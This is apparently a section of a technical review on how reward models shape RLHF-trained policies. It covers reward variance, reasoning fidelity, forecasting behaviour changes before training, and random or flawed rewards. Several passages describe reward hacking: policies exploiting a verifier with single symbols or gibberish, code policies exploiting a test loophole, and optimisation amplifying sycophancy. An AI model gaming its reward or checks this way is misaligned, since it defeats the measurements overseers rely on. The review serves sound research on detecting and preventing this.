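The third theorem is about the choice of starting policy. Suppose that two different responses are both good, and each of two reward models gives 1 to one of them and −1 to everything else. For any number $T \ge 1$, there are two groups of starting policies, $\Pi$ and $\Pi'$, with the same average gold reward, such that

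$$\pi_0\in\Pi:\ t_\Delta(r)=O(1),\ \ t_\Delta(r')=\Omega(T); \qquad \pi_0\in\Pi':\ t_\Delta(r)=\Omega(T),\ \ t_\Delta(r')=O(1)$$

Policies in $\Pi$ often generate the response that $r$ rewards and almost never generate the one that $r'$ rewards, so $r'$ gives nearly all their responses −1. The reverse is true for policies in $\Pi'$. A benchmark that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't rank them correctly for both groups. This might help explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models did so badly with a Tulu policy, but nobody has measured the reward variance of those models.

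Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n, however close together its scores are.

### The Pythia experiment

To test whether this matters in practice, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy from the Pythia family of open models, using the open reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the starting policy from none to all. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, so it had perfect accuracy and very low variance.

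Each reward model then trained the policy with RLOO in three runs. After half a pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting policy's own responses. A measure that averaged reward variance with accuracy on both the policy's responses and the original dataset's had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain. For roughly the first full pass, training with a learned reward model worked better than training directly on the gold reward, which had a lower variance. With longer training, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. For the same gain, the perfectly accurate model moved the policy less in KL divergence.

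The contrast between 0.83 and −0.28 depends on the sixth reward model, which the experimenters built to have high accuracy but low variance. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses have a correlation of 0.999, so those five can't show which of the two properties helps the policy. The sixth shows that low variance can make an accurate reward model train a policy poorly, but not that this often happens with reward models people actually train. With six reward models, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation of 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98.

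The other versions of the experiment, all with a smaller Pythia policy, gave weaker results. These are the correlations with the gain in gold reward:

| Setting | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
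| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance predicted the proxy reward much better than accuracy did, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. This fits the theory, in which variance affects how fast the policy moves and accuracy affects whether it moves in a useful direction. Neither reliably predicted the gold reward by itself.

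The last row of the table concerns how the scores were scaled, which affects what "variance" means here. To put the reward models on a common scale, Razin and colleagues divided each one's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts. The average variance within a prompt is then roughly the share of the total spread that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. That share was 0.63 for the reward model trained entirely on the policy's own responses, 0.26 for ArmoRM and 0.11 for the altered ArmoRM. The rest comes from some prompts getting higher scores than others whatever the response. This part is somewhat arbitrary, because adding a constant to all of a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its preferences between responses. Yet a reward model with more of it has smaller differences between responses after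 scaling, and so produces smaller updates. When they instead divided by the typical spread within a prompt, the correlation between variance and the gold gain was only 0.28. They report, though, that changing the learning rate made no noticeable difference to the overall pattern.

A further experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. RM-Tulu-V2-8B scored 74.5 on *RewardBench*, well below GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's 90.9, but it produced the larger gain in gold reward for a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy (0.320 compared with 0.278). For the instruction-tuned version of that policy, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produced the larger gain (0.124 compared with 0.097). RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four, had the highest variance for all three small policies. As expected from that variance, training with it increased its own reward the most, but it never produced the best policy.

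Razin and colleagues don't know how best to train a reward model with higher variance. They suggest encouraging wider margins between chosen and rejected responses. Multiplying all the scores didn't change the pattern in their preliminary tests, probably because it also magnifies the noise in the gradient estimates.

### What GRPO does to the argument

RLOO, which the Pythia experiment used, keeps the size of the gaps between scores. GRPO usually removes it by replacing the score of each response $y_i$ with

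$$A_i = \frac{r(x,y_i)-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

Multiplying every score for a prompt by 0.001 shrinks the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the altered ArmoRM would train a policy under GRPO almost exactly as the original does. In the South African example, a group containing only the two common responses would produce the same update with either reward model, and most of the hundredfold difference in speed would disappear. Per-prompt normalisation removes the kind of low variance that the main experiment created, but Razin and colleagues didn't run GRPO with the altered ArmoRM.

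Normalisation doesn't completely remove the problem. If all the responses in a group get the same score, there are no differences to scale up, so the policy learns nothing from them. If a policy writes the only rewarded response once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight would include it. Normalisation can also do harm. If eight responses are equally good and their scores differ only by small errors, GRPO scales up those errors until they count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer on another prompt.

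Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with the four public reward models. They sampled two responses to each prompt, apparently for GRPO as well as RLOO. With two responses, dividing by the spread of the scores always gives one positive and one negative value of the same fixed size, however far apart the scores were. If their version of GRPO used this standard division, training depended only on which response scored higher. Two of the reward models, GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, each correctly ordered 70.0 per cent of pairs of responses from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. The gold reward rose by 0.131 with one and by 0.067 with the other. With the standard division, differences in reward variance couldn't have caused that gap, so the two reward models probably made different kinds of errors or lost accuracy at different rates as the policy changed. For a Llama policy of the same size,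 all four reward models gave about the same result.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out their reasoning before they say which response is better, so a tester can examine the reasoning as well as the verdict. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two open models of this kind, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. On HelpSteer3, a public set of human comparisons, the models were 74.7 and 74.1 per cent accurate. Their scores also differed by less than a point on the user votes in PPE and on a version of *RewardBench 2* that Lai and colleagues split into pairs.

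They then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. For each training prompt, the reward model compared the policy's response with a fixed response from another model, and the policy received a reward of 1 if its response won and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

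Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call spurious correctness, where a reward model picks the right response for a bad reason. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer sympathises and lists a few ways to recover, while the other gives a clinical account of anxiety and tells the person to practise more. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathising.

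To measure this, they needed a reference explanation for each pair. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google language model, wrote them all. For HelpSteer3 it merged the comments of three human reviewers, and for the other two test sets it saw the correct label and had to justify it. Gemini-3-Pro then picked out the deciding factors in each reference and checked whether the reward model had named them. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs with both the right verdict and matching reasons:

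$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{spurious share})$$

On HelpSteer3, the reasons did not match in 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's. The models' fidelity scores were therefore 30.6 and 44.5 per cent, and differed much more than their accuracies did.

Across all the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the policy's average score, and fidelity correlated at 0.95. The other two test sets gave similar results. They don't state how many reward models this covers, but it appears to be seven. Much of the gap comes from one of them, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores of the other six give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, a difference too small to establish with six reward models all built from Qwen3.

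A better test is to change a reward model's reasons while keeping its accuracy the same, and Lai and colleagues came close to this. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model as reward models, with the same data and settings. They rewarded one copy for every correct verdict and the other only for correct verdicts whose reasons also matched the reference. The two copies' accuracies were 72.9 and 73.1 per cent on HelpSteer3, and within a point of each other on the other two test sets. The spurious share on HelpSteer3 was 44.6 per cent for the first copy and 34.6 per cent for the second.

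The policy trained with the second copy averaged 59.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 57.6 for the first. With 14-billion-parameter reward models, the averages were 61.7 and 59.4, but the reward model trained on reasons was also slightly more accurate in that pair. With the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the second policy did better on open-ended conversation and mathematics, but worse on a test of long conversations and on following exact instructions, where it scored 26.9 compared with 30.3 for the first. Lai and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

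The bigger weakness is that Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. Tested as a reward model itself, it had the lowest spurious share of any model on all three test sets, including 1.6 per cent on the PPE votes, even though most of the others were more accurate there. It would tend to agree with explanations it had written, so a reward model would gain credit for reasoning like Gemini and lose it for giving a different but equally good reason. The reward models trained on reasons also learned from references by Gemini-3-Pro, which partly explains their high fidelity scores. The better policies they trained are more convincing evidence, because the benchmarks that measured those policies didn't use the references.

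Human annotators checked Gemini-3-Pro's grading on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and largely agreed with it, with an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they judged only whether the reasons matched the reference, not whether the reference was right. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a pair can have several valid explanations, but argue that the right reasons must be fairly objective because strong models such as GPT-5 rarely fail the check. That is some evidence, although strong language models may also share habits of explanation that people lack.

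A reward model's written explanation may not be the real reason for its verdict. The model could favour a response for its bullet points, then produce a respectable argument about sympathy, and a check of the explanation would not catch this. Many reward models output only a number, so they give no explanation to check. To find out what such a model rewards, a developer has to look at which of the policy's own responses score highest and what those responses have in common.

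## Forecasting the policy from its own samples before training

Before training starts, a developer can have the reward model score a few thousand of the policy's own responses. The scores show which responses the reward model would reinforce first. This tests the reward model on the particular policy it will train, which matters because Malik and colleagues found that a reward model with a high benchmark score can be a poor match for a given policy.

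*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* applies this idea to predict what will happen if a developer edits or replaces the reward model. Wang and colleagues forecast a direction of change for each behaviour, such as length or the use of headers, instead of giving the reward model one score.

### A covariance for each behaviour

Suppose a small training update multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta r(x,y)}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The step size $\eta$ is small, so $e^{\eta r}$ is close to $1+\eta r$. For any feature $f$ of a response, such as its length, the new average is

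$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f\,e^{\eta r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta r}]}\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}[f]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}[fr]}{1+\eta\,\mathbb{E}[r]}\approx\mathbb{E}[f]+\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,r)$$

The averages on the right are over the current policy's responses to one prompt. Length therefore rises if longer responses tend to score higher and falls if they tend to score lower.

Now take two copies of the policy and train one with the old reward model and the other with the new one. The difference between them depends only on the change in score, $\Delta r = r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}$. Averaged over prompts, and with a coefficient $\kappa$ to cover many steps, the forecast is

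$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f]\approx\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)\big]$$

Early in training, $\kappa$ is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. If training reached the optimum of the RLHF objective, $\kappa$ would be $1/\beta$.

As an example, suppose the policy has four equally likely answers to the question about South Africa's president.

| Answer | Words | Old score | New score | Change |
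|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| B | 40 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| C | 60 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| D | 120 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

The average length is 60 words and the average change in score is zero. The covariance is therefore

$$\frac{(-40)(0.4)+(-20)(0.2)+(0)(0.1)+(60)(-0.7)}{4}=-15.5$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the formula predicts that answers will average 1.55 words shorter after one update with the new reward model than with the old one. This is very close to the true difference of 1.56 words, from exact average lengths of 59.80 and 61.36. The forecast is poor with $\eta = 5$, where the formula predicts a difference of 77.5 words but the true difference is about 50. It also predicts that the old reward model would raise the average length to 127.5 words, which is longer than any of the four answers.

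The formula also fits the earlier result about reward variance, since the covariance of the reward with itself is its variance. If the feature is the gold reward, the covariance is the correlation between the two rewards times the product of their standard deviations.

### The recipe

Wang and colleagues give a procedure for comparing two reward models before training:

1. Sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy, with the sampling settings that training will use.
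2. Score every response with both reward models, on the scale that training will use. For GRPO, divide each model's scores by their standard deviation within the prompt.
3. For each behaviour of interest, compute its covariance with the change in score within each prompt, then average over prompts.
4. Do the same for a measure of quality, such as the scores of a stronger judge.
5. Read the sign of each covariance as the direction of change. To forecast the size, use a coefficient fitted to an earlier edit of the same system.
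6. During training, track the KL divergence from the starting policy, because the forecast of quality may fail once it is large.
7. At a checkpoint, take new samples and repeat the first three steps.

A program can count words or headers, so forecasting those features requires no human labels. Forecasting quality takes more work. With 200 prompts, a person or a program has to grade 3,200 responses, although the developer can reuse the grades for any other reward model tried on the same policy.

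### Fifty-four runs with the forecasts fixed in advance

To test the method, Wang and colleagues needed to control how their edits affected the scores. They built on the policies and reward models from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), where the policy has 1.7 billion parameters. The parent policies were six copies of this policy, each trained for 600 steps with a different random seed.

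They then made eight edited versions of the reward model. The training data included pairs that differed only in one feature, such as the same response with and without headers. Changing the labels on these pairs raised or lowered the reward for headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They trained a ninth reward model, the placebo, on the same pairs with labels that kept the original preferences. Each of the six parents was trained against each of the nine reward models, which gave 54 runs of 200 steps each. They sampled the responses and fixed every forecast before the first run.

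In two of the edits, one making summaries worth more and the other making headers worth less, the responses grew until 48 and 30 per cent of them, respectively, hit the length limit. The original plan excluded such cases from the main analysis. The other six edits gave 24 forecasts for the four formatting features, and 20 of these had the same sign for all six parents. All 20 were correct at the end of training.

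The rival method, called the price predictor, also got all 20 directions right. It deletes a feature from a response, measures how far the score drops, and uses the change in that drop to forecast the policy. The directions were probably not very hard to predict, since a policy trained on a reward model that gives more credit for headers can be expected to produce more headers. The methods differ more in how well they predicted the sizes of the changes. The table gives the percentage of the observed change that each method explained, where 100 would mean no error.

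| Feature | Covariance | Price predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71 | 87 |
| List markers | 91 | 66 |
| Length | 84 | 7 |
| All three | 82 | 50 |

Almost all of the covariance method's advantage comes from length. The price predictor has no price for length because no edit can remove it from a response and leave the rest unchanged. When headers become more valuable, the longer responses that contain them also score higher, and the covariance method captures this from the scores. The price predictor did better on headers themselves. Adding back the two excluded edits leaves the covariance method's overall result almost unchanged at 83 per cent, but lowers the price predictor's to 15 per cent.

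The 82 per cent figure is only partly a forecast, because Wang and colleagues fitted a coefficient for each feature to the results of these same runs. It shows that the method predicted the relative sizes of the changes. The fitted coefficients were between 41 and 49, whereas the optimum of the RLHF objective implies $1/\beta = 200$, which would have overestimated the changes by a factor of four to five.

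### Replacing the whole reward model

A harder test applied the same coefficients to new reward models. Training continued from three of the parents, with either the original reward model or one of three replacements. Two replacements used the same base model as the original, Qwen, but were trained on 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons instead of 3,000. The third was a Llama model trained on 20,000 comparisons.

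The covariance correctly predicted the direction of all seven changes that had a consistent sign across the parents, and explained 66 per cent of the observed change. This result is more convincing than the 82 per cent because nothing was left to fit. The prediction was least accurate for the Llama model, which led the policy to add about three and a half times as many headers as predicted. In a separate batch that repeated the controlled edits with GRPO, the method correctly predicted the direction of all 22 consistent changes and explained 75 per cent of the change, but it used newly fitted coefficients.

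The Llama replacement is the most interesting case for anyone choosing a reward model by accuracy, because the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Llama models trained on 20,000 comparisons averaged 79.7 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs, and Qwen models trained on 3,000 averaged 79.5 per cent. But the covariance with the gold reward predicted that switching would help, and after 200 steps the policy's gold reward was 0.07 standard deviations higher than if it had stayed with the old model. Part of the gain may have come simply from changing reward models, because the parent policies had already spent 600 steps learning to exploit the old one.

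### Right for thirty steps, wrong after two hundred

The developer also needs to know whether an edit will reduce overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues measure overoptimisation by the gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward, which they call rent. They score every policy with the original reward model so that the gap is comparable across runs. They forecast the change in the gap by replacing length with the gap in the covariance formula.

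Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six controlled edits almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77. The edit with the best forecast mainly made headers worth less and list markers worth more. It produced the largest early reduction in the gap, 0.03 standard deviations, but by the end of training it had increased the gap by about 0.23, more than any other edit.

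The early differences were tiny compared with the later ones, so a correct early ranking is of limited use to a developer who plans to train longer. The ranking observed after 30 real training steps would have been equally misleading, because it also reversed later. The ranking of the same edits reversed again in a repeat that equalised the spread of the scores, and again under GRPO.

For the three replacement models, the forecast gave the right order both early and at step 200, and all of them reduced the gap. This is encouraging, but three models have only six possible orders. The replacements were also an easy case in one respect, since the gold reward had labeled all their training pairs and training on more such pairs should bring a reward model closer to the gold reward.

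It isn't clear why the controlled edits reversed. Most of the late increase came from a fall in gold reward, and it was largest where the policy had moved furthest in KL divergence. The policy moved especially far after edits that made headers worth less. In a follow-up test planned in advance, it again moved further after such an edit, but the gold reward did not fall in proportion to the distance. When Wang and colleagues sampled these policies again at step 400, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled with a KL penalty of 0.02 and changed sign with a penalty of 0.005. A forecast from the starting samples could not have shown either change.

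A forecast can also reverse because strong optimisation gives great weight to a few high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact change at the optimum of the RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(f,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

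This is close to the simple covariance divided by $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, but when $\beta$ is small, the exponential makes the highest scores dominate. Suppose a user states a false belief, and half of the policy's answers agree with it. Every answer that corrects the user scores 1. Of the answers that agree, 99 per cent score 0 and 1 per cent score 3. Agreement has the lower average score, so weak optimisation reduces it to 30 per cent of answers at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.25$, 97 per cent of answers agree with the user.

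The exact formula would predict this reversal only if the samples contained enough of the rare answers. If one response in a thousand had an invented citation, as in the earlier example, 3,200 samples would include about three. Best-of-n selection on the same samples would have the same limitation.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better answers either. In the South African example, suppose the gold rewards of the four answers are 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.9. The change in score then has a covariance of about −0.07 with both the gap and the gold reward. The edit would reduce overoptimisation as measured by the gap, but the policy would improve less than with the old reward model. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they applied their forecast to 13 earlier changes to the training reward, such as length penalties, whose results they already knew. At step 100, the forecast had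 a correlation of 0.97 with the change in the gap but only 0.40 with the change in gold reward.

The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models from Skywork. On 444 test pairs, the two models agreed with each other 91 per cent of the time, and two judge models from another family agreed with their average 85 and 86 per cent of the time. No people judged the policies, so anything that both Skywork models wrongly reward would count as quality. This weakens the forecasts of the gap and of gold reward, but not those of length and formatting, which never use the gold reward.

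Both kinds of forecast were tested only on a small policy. All six parents came from one 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the agreement between them shows that the results hold across random seeds, but not whether they hold across models. At this scale, the 54 training runs took only 770 GPU-hours, or about 14 each, so a developer could simply train both policies. The method would save far more compute on a large policy, but the experiment doesn't show whether one 200-step coefficient would work as well there.

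### What other forecasts need

The covariance covers only behaviours that somebody has thought to measure. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, avoid this by building an approximation of the trained policy, whose answers the developer can read. They start with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ that earlier training produced from the same starting policy with other rewards, and combine them as

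$$\hat\pi\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\prod_{k=1}^{K}\big(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)^{\alpha_k}$$

Each $\pi$ is the probability that a policy gives to a response. The formula gives exactly the policy that training would produce if the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones and every policy is optimal for its reward. Otherwise, it gives an approximation. The developer scores a small set of responses with the new reward model and chooses the weights $\alpha_k$ that best reproduce those scores. In practice, the method applies the formula one token at a time.

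Hamidieh and colleagues tried to predict the result of training a 0.6-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They combined five policies trained with smaller reward models from the same family. The combination matched the trained policy's gain in reward and was closer to that policy than a second training run with the 8-billion-parameter model was. Predictions for unrelated rewards were less reliable, but a low coverage score predicted many of the failures. This score measures how well the old policies can reproduce the new reward model's scores on held-out responses. Of 23 predictions with good coverage, 3 failed by both of the study's measures, compared with 15 of the other 27. The researchers have not tested whether the method reveals rare exploits that are absent from the scored responses.

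In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) learn from complete runs how to forecast the later stages of training. Their policies write code, and the reward comes from automatic tests with a known loophole. The aim is to predict the step at which at least half of the responses exploit the loophole. How often the policy exploits it before training predicts this step poorly, because the step also depends on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of samples.

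SimHack assigns each prompt probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit or some other response, and learns from earlier runs how success with one prompt changes those probabilities for others. Fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, it predicted the median onset of the exploit for a 4-billion-parameter policy under eight new training set-ups with an error of 11.3 per cent. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up differed from five further runs by 23.5 per cent, because the onset varies so much by chance. However, the method needs a program that detects the exploit, and the new runs used the same pool of prompts as the earlier ones.

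Two simpler measurements have narrower uses. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterwards. Pass@k may help a developer decide whether a policy is ready for training, but it doesn't compare reward models. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the starting policy's responses. If the correlation is weak, its method keeps the policy closer to its starting point during training.

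| Forecast | What it predicts | What the developer needs besides samples |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance (Wang and colleagues) | How behaviours change after an edit | Scores from the old and new reward models |
| Exact formula (Shapira and colleagues) | How one behaviour changes from the start | Scores from one reward model and labels for the behaviour |
| PoEM (Hamidieh and colleagues) | An approximate policy to read | Policies already trained on other rewards, and scores from the new one |
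| SimHack (Deng and colleagues) | When a known exploit becomes common | Records of earlier training runs and a detector |
| Pass@k (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*) | Whether training is likely to work well | Questions with checkable answers |

A developer with one policy and two candidate reward models could use the covariance before training. It is most useful for finding unwanted incentives, such as higher rewards for longer answers. To judge quality after hundreds of steps, the developer would still have to train the policy and keep checking it.

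## What a policy's result does and does not say about its reward model

A policy's score depends on more than its reward model. Gleave and colleagues objected that a good reward can look bad if training fails. A worthless reward can also look good if the starting model would improve under almost any reward, if training stops before a flaw appears, or if the judge shares the reward model's faults.

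### Improvement without information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so a reward that carried no information produced 74 per cent of that gain. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported gains of 13.8 points from rewarding only the answer's format and 24.1 points from rewarding answers that matched wrong labels.

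The same rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. Shao and colleagues argue that training can strengthen a useful habit the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often works through a problem in Python-like code, without running it, and does better on mathematics when it uses this method. With spurious rewards, the share of responses containing such code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent.

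They attribute this to clipping in GRPO, which stops raising the probability of a token (a word or part of one) once it has risen by a set proportion. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6. A token that starts at 0.85 would have a limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restricts its rise. Random updates could therefore favour whatever the model was already likely to write.

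Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. They gave models only the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 per cent correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 per cent and answered 2.4 per cent correctly. On a newly released set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2 per cent correctly.

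Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that contamination was the main cause of the earlier gains. But the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in other ways, so a habit that helps with MATH-500 might not help with them. They were long calculations with decimal answers, and the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses.

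Some of the gain may also come from testing the starting model badly. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, which wraps each question in a fixed format, greatly lowered the Qwen model's score before training. Much of the apparent improvement only restored the performance the model already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than those from official or standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

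*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes that clipping or contamination explains the gains from random rewards. In its runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards often helped without clipping and could do harm with it. Random rewards also raised the MATH-500 score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps. That run had no clipping, and it later became unstable and the score fell sharply. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model made no similar gain. The paper's conclusion that contamination doesn't account for the improvements goes too far, because it also reports that the Llama model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen model's result shows only that contamination isn't enough by itself.

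Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. Suppose that $n_c$ of a group of $G$ responses are correct. If the rewards are also correct, and one subtracts the group's average reward from each, the correct responses' rewards add up to $n_c(1-n_c/G)$. With coin tosses, the sum is zero on average. The expected loss is therefore

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if either 2 or 14 are. Since the total is the same for 2 as for 14, it can't explain why stronger models gain more. Chen, Li and colleagues add that when most responses are correct, less of the loss comes from groups where rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded right ones. This may explain why training is steadier, but a small loss relative to a correct reward doesn't show that the policy improves on the starting model.

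In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the starting model from the effect of the responses it writes. They took two checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after its developers switched to more task-focused data. They sampled responses from each checkpoint, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on identical copies of this data. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over 16 runs, in percentage points.

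| Source of the responses | Gain of the earlier checkpoint | Gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

With the same responses and rewards, the later checkpoint gained 3.9 points more in one case and 10.8 more in the other. Mao and colleagues also saw gains on synthetic problems, so memorised answers can't fully explain the improvement.

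The averages don't show how much luck affected individual runs. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's responses, the average gain was 4.5 points, but nearly all of it came from one run that rose from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent. The other fifteen gained about 0.4 points on average. The 13.7-point average depends less on a single run, and is still about 11.7 without the best one. A developer whose only run was the one that reached 80 per cent would think the random reward was excellent.

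Matching the starting models by accuracy wouldn't remove the problem. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5 per cent on synthetic arithmetic. With correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5 per cent, while the best run from the other reached 55 per cent.

A policy's gain over its starting model is weak evidence that the reward model is good, because some of the gain may come from training alone. Comparing two reward models on the same starting model is fairer, because both policies get that improvement. But if the starting model improves under almost any reward, a bad reward model may look nearly as good as a good one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9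 per cent with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed.

### A better verifier and a worse policy

Verifiers check a response against a known answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested them both directly and by training policies with them. Verifiers that follow fixed rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14 per cent of right ones on average, because they can't always recognise equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

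Huang and colleagues therefore had a 1.5-billion-parameter language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected, and they also fine-tuned a copy of it for the job. The direct test measures precision and recall on only these rejected answers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the model accepts. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 41.0 on six mathematics tests before training.

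| Verifier | Precision and recall of the added model (%) | Policy's best average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | – | 55.0 |
| Rules and the original model | 68 and 49 | 57.3 |
| Rules and the fine-tuned model | 73 and 62 | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned verifier was better on both direct measures but trained a worse policy than the original did. After about 450 steps, the rewards it gave shot up, while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy's responses later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish, which the verifier accepted. On another set of training problems, the policy scored 55.5 with the fine-tuned verifier and 58.7 with the original. The fine-tuned verifier also saw the original question, so fine-tuning wasn't the only change.

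This is good evidence for testing the policy, since ordinary accuracy gave no warning of the collapse. But the result depended on when the developer tested the policy. The scores in the table come from each run's best checkpoint, so they leave out the collapse. A developer who stopped at step 400 would have seen no sign of it, and a policy about as good as the one trained with rules alone.

The original model had weaknesses that its successful training run didn't reveal. Huang and colleagues later paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of deliberately bad answers. The model accepted 23.6 per cent of the answers made of empty symbols and 20.8 per cent of the gibberish, although the policy had exploited neither weakness during training. The researchers suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find these weaknesses. A stronger policy might, so a training run without exploitation is only evidence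 about policies of similar ability.

Huang and colleagues' direct probe found the weaknesses but couldn't show which verifier the policy would exploit. The fine-tuned model accepted slightly more of the empty symbols (29.5 per cent) but only half as much of the gibberish (10.6 per cent). The probe was more useful for xVerify-3B-Ia, a verifier that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. It accepted at most 1.1 per cent of the bad answers in each of the six main categories, and when they trained a policy with it, the verifier's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

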